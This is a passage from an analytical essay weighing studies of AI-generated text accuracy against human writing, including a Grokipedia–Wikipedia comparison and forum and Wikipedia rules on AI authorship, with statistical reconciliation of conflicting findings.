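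Most of the faults in the hand-checked sentences were minor, mainly loose paraphrases or background that was missing from the article but usually correct. The researchers estimate that invented claims made up about 5% of the inaccuracies, or less than 1% of all sentences. Many contradictions were slips, such as attributing a statement to several people when the article had named one. The 40% chance of an error on a 20-sentence page, calculated earlier from the 2.5% rate, therefore includes many errors that few readers would care about.

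"Neither" is the browser equivalent of a failed verification, and at 20.1% for Chrome it is not rare. The study also treated each news article as correct, so a summary that repeated a reporter's mistake counted as accurate.

Peer reviews, researchers' written assessments of each other's papers, allow a direct comparison between AI and human writing. In *Sem-Detect*, Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) were building a detector for AI-generated reviews and suspected that such reviews would contain more factual errors, which would help to identify them. They took published human reviews of 30 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had four language models review the same papers.

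A model split each review into separate claims, and a classifier discarded about a quarter of the claims as too general to check, such as praise for clear writing. Another model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compared the remaining claims with the paper and flagged only plain falsehoods about what the paper contains, such as a complaint that the method had not been tested on open-source models when the paper reports those tests. It did not flag anything that could have been a misunderstanding or a matter of opinion.

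Human reviews contained 0.32 such hallucinations on average, while the models' averages ranged from 0.03 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.17 for Qwen3-235B. The models made fewer errors even though their reviews were longer. In the full set of reviews from that year's conference, the average AI-generated review made about 32 claims and the average human one about 23. If the 30 papers were typical, about one in 70 claims by human reviewers was false, compared with about one in 190 for the worst model.

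The sample was small and the judge was a model, which might have been lenient towards two of the four models that wrote reviews because they were earlier versions of Gemini. However, a model from another company had the lowest error rate, and Duarte and colleagues say their manual checks mostly agreed with the judge. They think AI reviews may contain fewer errors because they discuss papers more superficially and make fewer specific claims. A human review that gets one experiment wrong but finds a real flaw in another may be more useful than an AI review that has no errors but misses the flaw.

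Both tasks put the facts in the model's input. A model summarising a council report can take each name and figure from the report, whereas one asked for Tasmania's seven best hot springs has to supply the names from what it learned in training. The researchers who tested the browsers contrast their results with the more serious problems found in earlier audits by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, in which chatbots had to find and combine sources to answer questions about the news.

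Working from a source does not guarantee accuracy, as the Wikipedia translations with invented paragraphs showed. But these studies make it plausible that an AI-generated page can be as accurate as a human one when its publisher starts from a good document, such as company accounts or meeting minutes. The number of AI-generated pages that start this way is unknown. Detectors score only wording, so they can't distinguish a careful write-up of real minutes from an article that a model produced from a headline alone.

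### Grokipedia

Grokipedia is a mixed case because much of it is copied from Wikipedia. When it launched in October 2025, 56% of its articles carried a notice saying that they were adapted from Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* compares nearly all of the 885,279 launch articles with their Wikipedia counterparts. The researchers split each article into short passages, used a model to represent each passage's meaning as a list of numbers, and calculated how closely the passages matched. On a scale where 1 means identical, the articles with the notice averaged 0.90 and the rest averaged 0.77.

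Even some articles without the notice contain passages copied word for word from Wikipedia. The entry on an Indian power station repeats the grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996". Some of Grokipedia's changes help the reader. Wikipedia described the career of the Canadian actress Ellen David in one very long sentence of film titles, which Grokipedia turned into a readable summary with a table.

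*How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) found a similar divide among 17,790 pairs of articles on heavily edited topics. One group of Grokipedia articles stayed close to Wikipedia in meaning and style, and the other diverged sharply. In the divergent group, the news media that Grokipedia cited most often were further to the right, mainly in articles on history, religion, literature and art.

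None of these figures measures accuracy. If Grok got one date wrong while copying an article, the similarity score would barely change, and a completely rewritten article could score low and be entirely correct. Where Grokipedia matches Wikipedia, any accuracy comes from the volunteers who wrote the original, so the copied articles are not evidence that a model can write a reliable encyclopedia.

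Source quality is at least a closer indicator of accuracy than similarity to Wikipedia is, and Grokipedia's sources are weaker where it departs from Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of sources whose reliability they have often discussed, and they have blacklisted some. Among Grokipedia articles without a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia, 11.7% cited at least one blacklisted source, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia's citations include 42 to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and 34 to the conspiracy site Infowars, while Wikipedia had none to either.

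The difference was in the same direction when the researchers used reliability scores that combine outside ratings of news sites, so it did not appear only under Wikipedia's own standards. Sites in the upper part of that scale supplied 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Blacklisted sources were still only about 0.1% of Grokipedia's citations, so most articles did not depend on them.

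Grokipedia has about twice as many citations as Wikipedia in total, but Yasseri and Mohammadi found significantly fewer per word because its articles are much longer. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) reports the same for articles on 200 core topics, collected in September 2026.

The studies disagree about whether Grokipedia relies more on academic sources than Wikipedia does. *What did Elon change?* says it does, and counts 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most cited, compared with two among Wikipedia's. In *Epistemic Substitution*, academic sources made up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations than of Wikipedia's in 88% of the core-topic pairs. Different methods may explain some of the disagreement. The 100 most cited sites supply only about a quarter of Grokipedia's citations, and those citations come from the whole encyclopedia, most of which covers less central topics.

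*LLMpedia*, described above, checked accuracy claim by claim and found Grokipedia less accurate than its AI-written rival, even though Grokipedia's wording was closer to Wikipedia's.

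## The case that the objection is to missing human authorship, not to errors

Some readers would not want AI-generated text even if models working from good documents made no more mistakes than careful writers do. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2025), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, interviewed fifteen moderators of Reddit forums that restrict AI-generated content. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for simple explanations of difficult subjects, said that even if a model gave an accurate answer, "the purpose of this site is for people to write in ...". People who just want the facts can already use Google and Wikipedia.

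On this view, someone reading a post is entitled to assume that a person thought it, means it and can answer for it. An AI-generated post breaks that assumption even if it contains no errors.

People who object to missing human authorship usually have several complaints at once. They say that nobody made an effort, nobody can answer for the text, they came to talk to people, and volunteers have to clear up the mess. These complaints can lead to different decisions when a site has to judge a hard case, such as a comment that a person wrote and a model polished.

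### Effort

The complaint about effort has its own abbreviation, "ai;dr" ("AI; didn't read"), a play on "tl;dr" ("too long; didn't read"). Furze (2026), in *AI;DR*, traces it to a joke on the social network Mastodon in September 2024. It caught on in February 2026, when a developer's blog post titled "ai;dr" reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The developer asked why anyone should read something nobody had bothered to write.

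Writing a comment used to take longer than reading it, so readers could assume that someone had thought the point worth a few minutes. With a language model, the writing can take less time than the reading. A commenter on the forum LessWrong called writing something yourself a "proof-of-work", a computing term for a calculation that is hard to do and easy to check. The comparison only partly fits, because readers can't check how much work went into a text.

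LessWrong is a forum mostly about reasoning and AI. Its 2025 rules, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, required people who used AI for writing assistance to spend at least one minute per 50 words, add significant value and vouch for everything in the result. But readers don't see this kind of effort, as Furze points out with the example of an author who feeds a model their own notes, rejects most of its suggestions and rewrites the draft until it sounds right. He compares this to a 1990s experiment in which people tapped well-known tunes for others to name. The tappers expected listeners to recognise about half of the tunes, but the listeners recognised 3 out of 120.

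Effort is also a poor reason to ban all AI text, since a person can work hard on an AI draft or dash off a worthless comment without AI. Gwern's *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* allows people to post AI text if they have improved it enough to be worth reading, or if they openly present it as a sample of AI writing. Someone who cares only about effort should be content with that policy.

### Someone to answer for the text

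Programmers who review other people's contributions often want, more specifically, an author who understands the work. *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, a proposal for a widely used set of programming tools, would require contributors to check whatever a model wrote for them and answer questions about it without resorting to "I don't know, an LLM did it". Under such a rule, contributors may use as much AI as they like if they have read and understood every line.

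LessWrong's moderators went further in 2026, when they replaced their rules on AI writing. The earlier rules included a ban on the typical style of an AI assistant, which in practice amounted to a ban on AI writing. The moderators enforced it fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones. They explained the change in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, drawing on an essay that argues AI text is not testimony. Testimony here means a statement that listeners take as showing what the speaker believes.

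According to the essay, readers care mainly about the mind that produced the words, and language models, as of 2025, have none, so nobody should share their text as if a person had written it. The moderators don't rely on the claim about machine minds. They object because someone other than the poster chose the words. If a reader asks why the poster is so confident of a claim, the poster may have to admit that they didn't write the sentence and aren't that confident. The reader was then misled about the poster's beliefs, even if the claim itself is true.

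The new rules follow this reasoning closely. They define "LLM output" as text that a model wrote, even if a person then revised it, and text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised. All of it must go into a marked block that names the model. The definition excludes human writing that a model only lightly edited, as well as facts and arguments that someone found with a model's help but wrote up in their own words. The rules therefore require a label for a chatbot's accurate statistic if the poster copies the wording, but not for a false one that the poster has rephrased. One commenter thought this was backwards and cared far more about whether the facts came from a model than whether the wording did.

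Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, objected that the rules would force him to label several of his most popular posts. He dictates a full draft, has a model turn it into prose in his own style, and edits the result. He proposed letting authors declare that they stand by a text as if they had written it. A moderator replied that he was happy with Nanda's posts and with dictation in general, but that he didn't trust people to judge this correctly and that even respected users got it wrong too often. Another user, who was two-thirds of the way through a long series made in a similar way, was ready to vouch for the text and said that he couldn't tell it from his normal writing. He later reported that the drafts were "basically useless" for other readers and that he was rewriting them by hand. He mostly blamed his dictation, which had left out too much, rather than the model.

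Human writing doesn't always meet this standard either, as another commenter pointed out, because people often reread their own sentences and find they said something they didn't mean. Much of what's on the web was never testimony. If the owner of Tasmania Tours had paid a human freelancer for the article on hot springs, readers still wouldn't have learned what he believed. The demand for an accountable author makes most sense on forums, blogs and opinion pages, where readers think they are hearing from the person named as the author.

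LessWrong's members disagree about the purpose of the site's rules on AI writing. In *A letter to the editor*, a new member was surprised at how many posts moderators had rejected on suspicion of AI use. Someone replied that the policy was really about quality and that nobody minded skilful use. Another user read the 2026 change as the end of that approach. The rules have since become stricter for newcomers, and a note in *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* now bars first-time writers from using any AI text.

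### Conversation between people

Hacker News includes the reason in its rule: "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans." The site added the rule to its guidelines on 11 March 2026, according to AIToolly (2026), a site that collects AI news. But the moderator dang wrote in 2025 that Hacker News had never allowed generated comments, even long before ChatGPT. He was reluctant to put this in the official guidelines, partly because the subject was changing quickly and partly because users were handling it well themselves.

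A Hacker News comment that is correct and entirely the user's own idea still breaks the site's rules if a model edited it. Concerns about effort or accuracy would not justify a rule that strict. It makes sense only if the aim is for people to read each other's own words, even clumsy ones.

Several of the Reddit moderators described the same aim. On r/changemyview, people post an opinion and others try to change their mind, which doesn't work if the opinion is ChatGPT's. One of its moderators remarked that people who want to argue with ChatGPT can do that on their own. Members were outraged when they learned that researchers had been posting undisclosed AI-generated text there. On r/WritingPrompts, where people practise writing fiction, an excellent AI-generated story defeats the purpose as much as a bad one, because nobody has practised writing.

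Merely suspecting that text is AI-generated can spoil an exchange. The Rust programming language project's *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026) describes the questions a reader has on seeing pasted AI text: "does the author actually care? Is there a person here at all?"

### The cost of checking

Unlike Hacker News's rule, English Wikipedia's rule for articles has little to do with authorship, at least on paper. Volunteer editors voted 40 to 2 for a new guideline on 20 March 2026, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using a model to generate or rewrite article content, because the result "often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies". The most relevant of these is verifiability, which means readers must be able to find what an article says in a published source.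 The earlier guideline, which Willison (2025) quotes, prohibited only using a model to write new articles from scratch.

Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reproduces the two exceptions to the ban as they stood a week after the vote. Editors may ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing and accept some of them after review, as long as the model adds no content. They may also use a model to translate articles from other Wikipedias, but according to Engadget's *Wikipedia has banned AI-generated articles* they must know the language well enough. Both exceptions are consistent with a concern about sourcing, as is the warning that a model's edits can change a sentence until the cited source no longer supports it. Editors need more than a suspicious style to justify sanctions, and should check whether the text complies with the content policies.

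Verifiability alone doesn't require a ban, however, because a careful editor could generate a paragraph, check every footnote and end up with text that satisfies all of Wikipedia's policies. The guideline forbids this too, most likely because finding out which editors have been careful takes a lot of work. Wiki Education's staff, for example, spent a month on their flagged articles. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, told 404 Media that reports about AI were overwhelming editors. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, describes a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist that wrote several articles in early March. Lebleu pointed out that an AI agent, a program that acts on its own, can run around the clock.

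Some Wikipedia editors care about human authorship for its own sake. Barkeep49, an influential editor who praised the guideline, told Adair that "it's important to Wikipedians that our content be written by humans". The site's rules for discussions also suggest this concern. According to Wiki Education, Wikipedia bars generative AI from talk pages, where editors argue about what an article should say. People don't have to provide sources for their opinions there, so verifiability can't be the main reason for the ban. Wikipedia's essay on large language models, which is advice rather than a rule, says editors may hide comments that are obviously AI-generated.

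Other sites had already restricted AI-generated text. German Wikipedia adopted a broad ban in February 2026, with almost two-thirds of voters in favor, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT's answers in December 2022, days after the chatbot's release. Its moderators said that too many of the answers were wrong and that people could produce them much faster than volunteers could check them. In March 2026 Lebleu still cited both policies as having paved the way for English Wikipedia's.

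Reddit's moderators have the same problem. A moderator of r/AskHistorians, where people answer history questions at length, said that pasting in AI text is fast but "a lot slower for people to assess", since somebody has to read the whole answer. Moderators of the largest forums also described organised attacks, such as accounts on r/news that used automated comments to build up karma before trying to push a political story. These complaints would apply equally to large amounts of low-effort human spam, and they would mostly disappear if checking text became as quick and easy as generating it.

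The three sites with the most detailed rules treat borderline cases very differently.

| Site | A model edited a person's text | A model translated the text | AI-generated text with a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News comments | Not allowed | No exception | Not allowed |
| English Wikipedia articles | Basic copyedits, after human review | Allowed from other Wikipedias, under separate guidance | Not allowed |
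| LessWrong posts | Light edits allowed, heavier ones need a label | Word-for-word translation of the writer's own text | Allowed in a marked block, but not from first-time writers |

### Reddit's rules

Such rules can be counted on Reddit, where volunteers write a separate set for each forum, or subreddit. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024), in *AI Rules?*, collected data on more than 300,000 subreddits in July 2023 and again in November 2024. They used a language model to identify rules about AI, after refining its instructions until it agreed closely with human labels. Of the 227,737 English-language subreddits in both collections, 1,348 (0.6%) had an AI rule in 2023 and 2,808 (1.2%) had one in 2024. Most subreddits publish no rules at all, and among those that did in 2024, about 4% had one on AI. Among the largest 1% of subreddits, the share with an AI rule rose from 8.4% to 17.1%.

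The reasons behind these rules offer only limited support for the authorship view. Lloyd and colleagues also sorted 4,458 AI rules by the reason given, and the most common were low quality (13%), inauthenticity (12%) and low effort (11%). Fewer than 1% cited inaccuracy, and fewer than 1% objected that AI content isn't human, as in a hip-hop forum whose moderators "believe Hip hop is human made". Much of the inauthenticity objection concerns doctored photographs rather than missing human authors. Moderators of celebrity subreddits give that reason for almost half of their AI rules, and most of their AI rules cover faked or heavily edited pictures.

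The rules are a limited guide to what people think about text. Only 7% mention text specifically, though many more cover AI "content" of any kind. At least 43% of the rules include none of the eleven reasons that the researchers looked for, since the shares for those reasons add up to 57%. More than half ban AI content without exceptions, and 18% involve disclosure.

Support groups were less likely to have an AI rule, though one might expect people there to care most about hearing from a human. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that moderators tend to write rules after a dispute, and that a forum whose members already agree may never need one.

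Authorship came up much more clearly in the interviews, which were mostly about text. Ten of the fifteen moderators said that AI content went against the purpose of their forums, which was to share posts made by people. Nine complained about quality, and only four specifically about false information. Eight had seen malicious uses. The interviewers looked for moderators whose forums restricted AI, so these numbers don't show what Reddit's moderators think in general. The interviews date from the summer of 2023, when AI prose was easier to dislike. Even so, a moderator worried only about accuracy would have had little reason to reject correct answers.

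### The genetic fallacy, and who bears the cost

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim or argument by its origin instead of its merits. *Opposing the Ban on AI-Generated/Edited Comments on HN*, a comment by a critic of the Hacker News rule, directly accuses the rule of this mistake. The critic argues that an insightful, well-reasoned comment is no less so because a model helped to write it. People already use spell-checkers, search engines and thesauruses, and nobody minds if a friend proofreads their comment, so the critic considers it arbitrary to draw the line at AI editing. In the critic's view, the site really wants to prevent shallow, low-effort posting, which its rules already prohibit. The critic also thinks that people who use AI to put their own ideas more clearly are still taking part in a human conversation, because the thought and the wish to join in are theirs.

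The critic adds that the ban most hurts people who have good ideas but don't write fluent English. Some moderators who restrict AI acknowledge this drawback. Three of the fifteen said AI could help non-native speakers improve their posts, and one of them also mentioned poor writers. A moderator of r/AskHistorians said it would be fine for an expert on German history to write an answer in German and have ChatGPT translate it, since the intellectual work would be the expert's own.

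As a partial solution, LessWrong's moderators had by October 2026 updated *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* to advise people who aren't fluent in English to write normally in their own language and then ask a model for a direct translation with no rewriting or embellishment. This doesn't help native speakers who struggle to write, who are left with light editing on LessWrong and don't have even that on Hacker News. Defenders of Hacker News's rule often say they would rather read rough English than a model's polish. They probably mean it, but a writer whose ideas have been dismissed because of bad grammar has good reason to doubt that everyone else feels the same.

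The charge of fallacy is weaker than the point about fluency. It applies to anyone who concludes that a comment must be wrong because a model wrote it. The Hacker News rule doesn't depend on that conclusion, because a comment can be true and still not be part of a conversation between people. LessWrong's policy doesn't either, because it concerns whether the poster believes the words, and who wrote them is relevant to that.

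### Origin as evidence

Origin can matter even to a reader who cares only about accuracy. Readers can judge an argument that sets out all its steps without knowing who made it, but most factual statements on the web don't come with such steps. From the sentence "Weldborough has hot springs" alone, a reader can only decide whether to trust whoever published it, so asking how the sentence was produced is no more a fallacy than asking whether a witness was at the scene.

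The value of knowing the origin depends on how well readers can check for themselves. Suppose that a fraction *e* of articles of some kind contain an error, and that a reader who looks an article over fails to notice the problem in a fraction *k* of the faulty ones. If the reader never rejects a good article, then among the articles that pass

chance of an error = (*e* × *k*) / (*e* × *k* + 1 − *e*).

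In the newspaper audit, *e* was 41% for AI-generated articles and 5% for human-written ones. The programmers who compared answers to Stack Overflow questions failed to recognise 39% of the wrong ones. The two studies are so different that combining their figures gives only an illustration. At those rates, an AI-generated article that passed the reader's check would still have a 21% chance of containing an error, compared with 2% for a human-written one. If the check caught every error, *k* and both chances would be zero. Knowing the article's origin would then give the reader no further information about its accuracy, and rejecting it because of its origin would be a fallacy.

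The same reasoning can favour AI. In the comparison of peer reviews, human reviewers made more false statements about the papers than any of the models, so a reader who cared only about such errors should have trusted the AI reviews more. Readers also can't use origin as evidence unless they know it, and they usually don't when the author says nothing.

Lloyd and colleagues, who interviewed the moderators, think better models may resolve the complaints about accuracy and bad prose. They are less sure whether people will keep objecting that no person did the writing. People may come to see AI as they see spell-checkers and stop minding, or they may mind more as AI text spreads and look for places that don't allow it.

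## Why the accuracy studies disagree

Russell and colleagues found errors in 41% of AI-generated newspaper articles and 5% of human-written ones, yet Dolezal and colleagues found no rise in the web's error rate as AI text spread. These results would conflict only if they answered the same question. Arguments about AI and accuracy tend to run three questions together:

- Does a model make more errors than a person doing the same task?
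- Do AI-generated pages, as publishers put them online, contain more errors than human-written ones?
- Has the web as a whole become less accurate?

These questions can have different answers. A model may write more accurately than the average freelancer, but publishers who use it may still put out worse pages if they stop checking them. Those pages may not change the web's average accuracy, because there are too few of them or because they replace pages that were just as bad.

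Duarte and colleagues ran the fairest test of models against people, comparing their assessments of the same papers. The human reviewers made more false statements than the models. Other studies test only the models. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* has no human summaries to compare with the AI ones. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) put 3,135 political questions to four chatbots with web search in May 2026, but no journalist answered the same questions.

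The newspaper audit is the main study of published pages that checked both AI and human work for factual errors. On Wikipedia, Wiki Education checked articles that a detector had flagged as AI-generated, while *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) separately measured how well the sources support 1,485 ordinary biographies. Only Dolezal and colleagues tested the web as a whole.

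| Study | Question | What it examines | What counts as an error | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duarte and colleagues | Same task | Human and AI reviews of 30 papers | Plain falsehood about the paper | Few papers, and a model as judge |
| *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* | Same task, AI side only | Summaries of 13,777 news articles | Sentence the article contradicts or doesn't support | No human summaries |
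| Wilde and colleagues | Same task, AI side only | Four chatbots' answers on politics | Claim that evidence clearly contradicts | No human answers |
| Russell and colleagues | Published pages | 100 AI-generated and 100 human-written news articles | At least one hallucination in the article | No matching by newspaper or topic |
| Wiki Education | Published pages, AI side only | 178 flagged Wikipedia articles | Claim missing from its cited source | No human-written articles |
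| Walden and colleagues | Published pages, ordinary articles only | 1,485 Wikipedia biographies | Claim missing from its cited source | Biographies only, and a model as judge |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Whole web | Monthly error rate against monthly AI share | Refuted claim | About 30 claims a month |

### How a large gap becomes a small rise

Let *p* be the share of pages that are AI-generated, *h* the error rate of human-written pages and *a* the error rate of AI-generated ones. The error rate of the whole web is then

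*E* = (1 − *p*) × *h* + *p* × *a*.

As in the earlier formula, AI raises this rate by the AI share times the gap between *a* and *h*.

The newspaper figures don't fit straight into this formula, because Russell and colleagues counted articles with at least one error while Dolezal and colleagues counted false claims. To convert one into the other, suppose that every article makes ten factual claims and that each has the same independent chance *q* of being wrong. The share of articles with an error is then 1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰. For human-written articles, 5% with an error means that about 0.5% of claims are wrong. For AI-generated articles, 41% means about 5.1%. If 35% of the web were AI-generated, then

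*E* = 0.65 × 0.5% + 0.35 × 5.1% = 2.1%,

which is 1.6 percentage points higher than it would be without AI. The web would have four times as many false claims as before, and a reader who checked 100 of them at random would still find about 98 that were right.

Ten claims per article is a guess. With twenty, the rise would be 0.8 points. The estimate also assumes that errors are independent, which we can check because Wilde and colleagues report errors both by answer and by claim. Claude Opus 4.7 made about 17 checkable claims per answer, and 4.3% of them were false. If the errors were independent, 53% of its answers would contain at least one, but only 41% did. The other three chatbots show the same pattern. Errors evidently cluster, so assuming independence understates the rate of false claims by 20% to 30%. Allowing for that, the newspaper gap implies a rise of between one and two points,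 or slightly more.

### What the web-wide test could have found

A test's power is its chance of finding an effect that exists. Dolezal and colleagues report neither a power calculation nor the total number of claims they checked, but their design limits the total to at most about 1,000. About a fifth of the annotators' 250 page assignments were repeats, which leaves about 200 different pages with at most five claims each. That is at most about 30 claims a month over the 33 months.

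With *n* months, the correlation must be about

tanh[(1.96 + 0.84) / √(*n* − 3)]

for a test to find it 80% of the time. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold and the 0.84 to the 80%. For 33 months the result is 0.47.

The example above would produce a much weaker correlation. Suppose the AI share rose steadily from zero to 35% over the period, so that the true rate of false claims rose from 0.5% to 2.1%. The true rate would then vary from month to month with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. But a sample of only 30 claims also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so

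expected correlation = 0.48 / √(0.48² + 2.08²) ≈ 0.23.

A test on 33 months of data would detect a correlation of that size only about 24% of the time. The annotators would have found roughly 13 false claims in total, and none in two-thirds of the months. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation, about one AI-written claim in six would have to be false.

The test's low power means it could miss a real rise, but its result is still somewhat informative. In the example, the correlation would be positive about nine times in ten, even when it was not statistically significant. Dolezal and colleagues found −0.19, and a value that low would occur only about once in a hundred attempts. Their data therefore fit poorly with the assumption that the newspaper gap applies unchanged to the whole web.

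It may not apply unchanged to ordinary web pages, which probably contain more errors than newspapers do. If 5% of the claims on human-written pages were false and the gap stayed the same, the extra noise would cut the power to about 10%, and a result of −0.19 would come up about once in twenty attempts. The 35% also includes AI-assisted pages. Nobody has measured their error rate, which may be much lower than that of fully generated pages. Annotators who spent less than two minutes on a claim will also have misjudged some.

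The two findings are therefore compatible. AI-generated newspaper articles can be much less accurate than human-written ones while the web's average accuracy changes too little to detect by checking 30 claims a month. The web-wide test makes a very large rise in inaccuracy unlikely, but a rise of a point or so is still possible.

### How far to trust the newspaper figures

The ratio of 8.2 between the newspaper error rates is uncertain because only five human-written articles contained errors. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 20, though even a threefold difference is large.

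Russell and colleagues don't say whether the people who checked the articles knew which ones the detector had flagged. Someone who expects an AI-generated article to be wrong may look harder for mistakes. This could inflate the ratio, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If the two groups were equally faulty, the checkers must have found 41 errors in the AI-generated articles but missed 36 of 41 in the human-written ones. If they missed half of the faulty human-written articles, the ratio would still be about four.

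The detector may matter more, because it determines which articles count as AI-generated. An editor who thoroughly reworks and fact-checks an AI draft may leave little for a detector to pick up. That article then lands in the human-written or mixed group, while unedited drafts stay in the AI-generated group. The error rate for flagged articles therefore describes AI text that still reads like AI text. Wiki Education treats a flag as a warning that the text will probably fail verification, not as proof of who wrote it, and says it has no good way of knowing how much AI text the detector misses.

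Detectors also differ in which texts they classify as fully AI-generated. Duarte and colleagues compared their own detector with Pangram's EditLens on reviews for a 2026 conference. EditLens classified 24% of the reviews as fully AI-generated and theirs classified 5%, mostly because theirs classified doubtful cases as human reviews polished by a model. The result of an accuracy comparison could therefore change noticeably depending on which detector it used.

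Pangram sells AI detection software, so it gains if people think AI text is common and unreliable. Two of its staff co-wrote the newspaper audit, it gives Wiki Education free use of its software, and it paid for the use of its detector in the web-wide study through a research grant. But that study found no rise in errors. Dolezal and colleagues say that they applied for the grant only after choosing the detector, and that Pangram had no part in the analysis. The company's involvement is a reason to want a replication by people without ties to it, but it doesn't explain why the results differ.

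### The human baseline on Wikipedia

After Wiki Education reported that more than two-thirds of the flagged articles failed verification, a Hacker News user asked what the rate was for unflagged articles, since bad citations had always been a problem on Wikipedia. Another user described a Wikipedia claim that the hosts of a technology podcast were from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The claim cited an episode of their own podcast that didn't support it. An editor had added the claim on 7 November 2022, about three weeks before ChatGPT's release.

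Walden and colleagues provide a rough baseline. They split the sentences of 1,485 biographies into small claims and had GPT-4o-mini compare each with the text of its cited source. The cited source did not support 26.5% of claims in the body of the articles, and 19.3% of claims in the opening sections had no support in the rest of the same article. The biographies' subjects came from earlier fact-checking research, so they are probably older and better known than the subjects student editors choose.

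A baseline this high changes the meaning of Wiki Education's figure. If a quarter of claims lack support and an article has ten cited claims, then the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.735¹⁰ ≈ 95%.

Nearly every ordinary article would fail by that standard, so a two-thirds failure rate is no evidence against AI. Wiki Education's stronger finding is that nearly every cited sentence failed in most of the flagged articles. That is far above the 26.5% of claims that failed in the other study, and the differences between the two studies are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

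Those differences probably make the baseline too high. Walden and colleagues could check only sources that are free to read online. Editors may also use one citation at the end of a paragraph to cover all of it, so a claim can look unsupported when its source is a sentence away. In the pilot, human annotators agreed only moderately on whether a source supported a claim. A careful person with access to every source would find fewer failures, which would further widen the gap between flagged articles and ordinary ones.

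### Who chooses AI

Publishers choose whether to use AI, and the ones who choose it may already be careless. Suppose that 45% of articles at careless newspapers contain an error and 3% at careful ones, whether a person or a model writes them. If careless newspapers published 90% of the AI-generated articles but only 5% of the human-written ones, an audit would find errors in 41% of the AI-generated articles and 5% of the human-written ones. These are the rates Russell and colleagues found, but in this example AI would have caused none of the difference between them.

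AI use varies by publisher, language and topic. More than 15% of the articles from two newspaper owners, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, showed AI use, compared with less than 1% of those from Nash Holdings and Hearst. The detector flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English and 8% of those in English. AI use was most common in weather articles and among the least common in articles about war and crime. A random sample of AI-generated articles therefore comes disproportionately from certain publishers and subjects. For this selection to explain the whole accuracy gap, though, nearly half of the human-written articles at careless newspapers would have to contain an error, and nobody has observed that.

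Wikipedia has a similar problem. Wiki Education's participants are mostly students who edit as coursework, and Hacker News users pointed out that a student who needs a grade may never have checked sources carefully. Some of the students who pasted in chatbot text would presumably have written unsupported sentences anyway.

A reader deciding whether to trust an AI-generated article doesn't need to know whether the model or the publisher is to blame for errors, since the article is equally likely to be wrong either way. But the cause matters to someone deciding whether to ban AI text, because a ban would do little if the same people kept making the same mistakes by hand.

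Selection also affects the web's average accuracy. When a careless company replaces its own human-written pages with AI-generated ones, the relevant *h* is that company's old error rate, and the web may get no worse. But when a content farm publishes thousands of pages it could never have paid people to write, those pages replace nothing, so the comparison is with the rest of the web, and even a mediocre error rate can lower the average.

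### Which errors count

Counting unsupported claims as errors, rather than only contradicted ones, can change a study's result more than switching models. In the browser study, the error rate is 2.5% if only contradicted sentences count and 17.2% if unsupported ones count too.

Dolezal and colleagues used the narrower definition of error, which is the most favourable to AI because it misses invented details that no source contradicts. Wiki Education counted claims that failed verification as errors, which is the definition least favourable to AI because some of those claims are true. This difference explains part of the disagreement between the two studies.

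Even the narrow definition is hard to apply. Wilde and colleagues asked specialists with fact-checking experience to judge individual claims as true or false, answering "false" only when evidence clearly contradicted the claim. Their agreement scored 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Most of the disagreement was about strictness. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly describe the UN Security Council as having a serious legitimacy problem, and the experts could reasonably differ on how many states must do so for the claim to be true. If specialists differ this much, recruits with a minute or two per claim will differ more, and random misjudgements weaken any measured correlation between AI use and errors.

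### Which models wrote the text

The published text in these studies is older than the studies themselves. Dolezal and colleagues' most recent pages date from May 2025, and the newspaper articles from summer 2025. Wiki Education's flagged articles go back to the first months of ChatGPT. The tests where AI did best mostly used later models, but they also gave the model a document to work from, so it's hard to say whether the newer models or the documents explain the better results.

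Newer models vary widely in accuracy. In Wilde and colleagues' test, 8.9% of GPT-5.5's answers contained at least one false claim, compared with 24.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 41.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 42.9% for Grok 4.3. The share of individual claims that were false was five times as high for the worst model as for the best. A single error rate for "AI" is therefore misleading. These chatbots could search the web and ran on high reasoning settings, whereas a company that produces search-engine pages in bulk has a strong financial incentive to use a cheaper setup.

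As AI models improve, a trend across the web would also become harder to see. Suppose the share of AI claims that are false fell steadily from 10% to 2% while AI text grew from nothing to 35% of the web. The extra errors would rise until AI text made up a little over a fifth of pages, then decline even as AI text kept spreading. A correlation between the AI share and the error rate measures only a straight-line relationship, so it would understate the harm done in the middle of the period.

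### A study that would settle it

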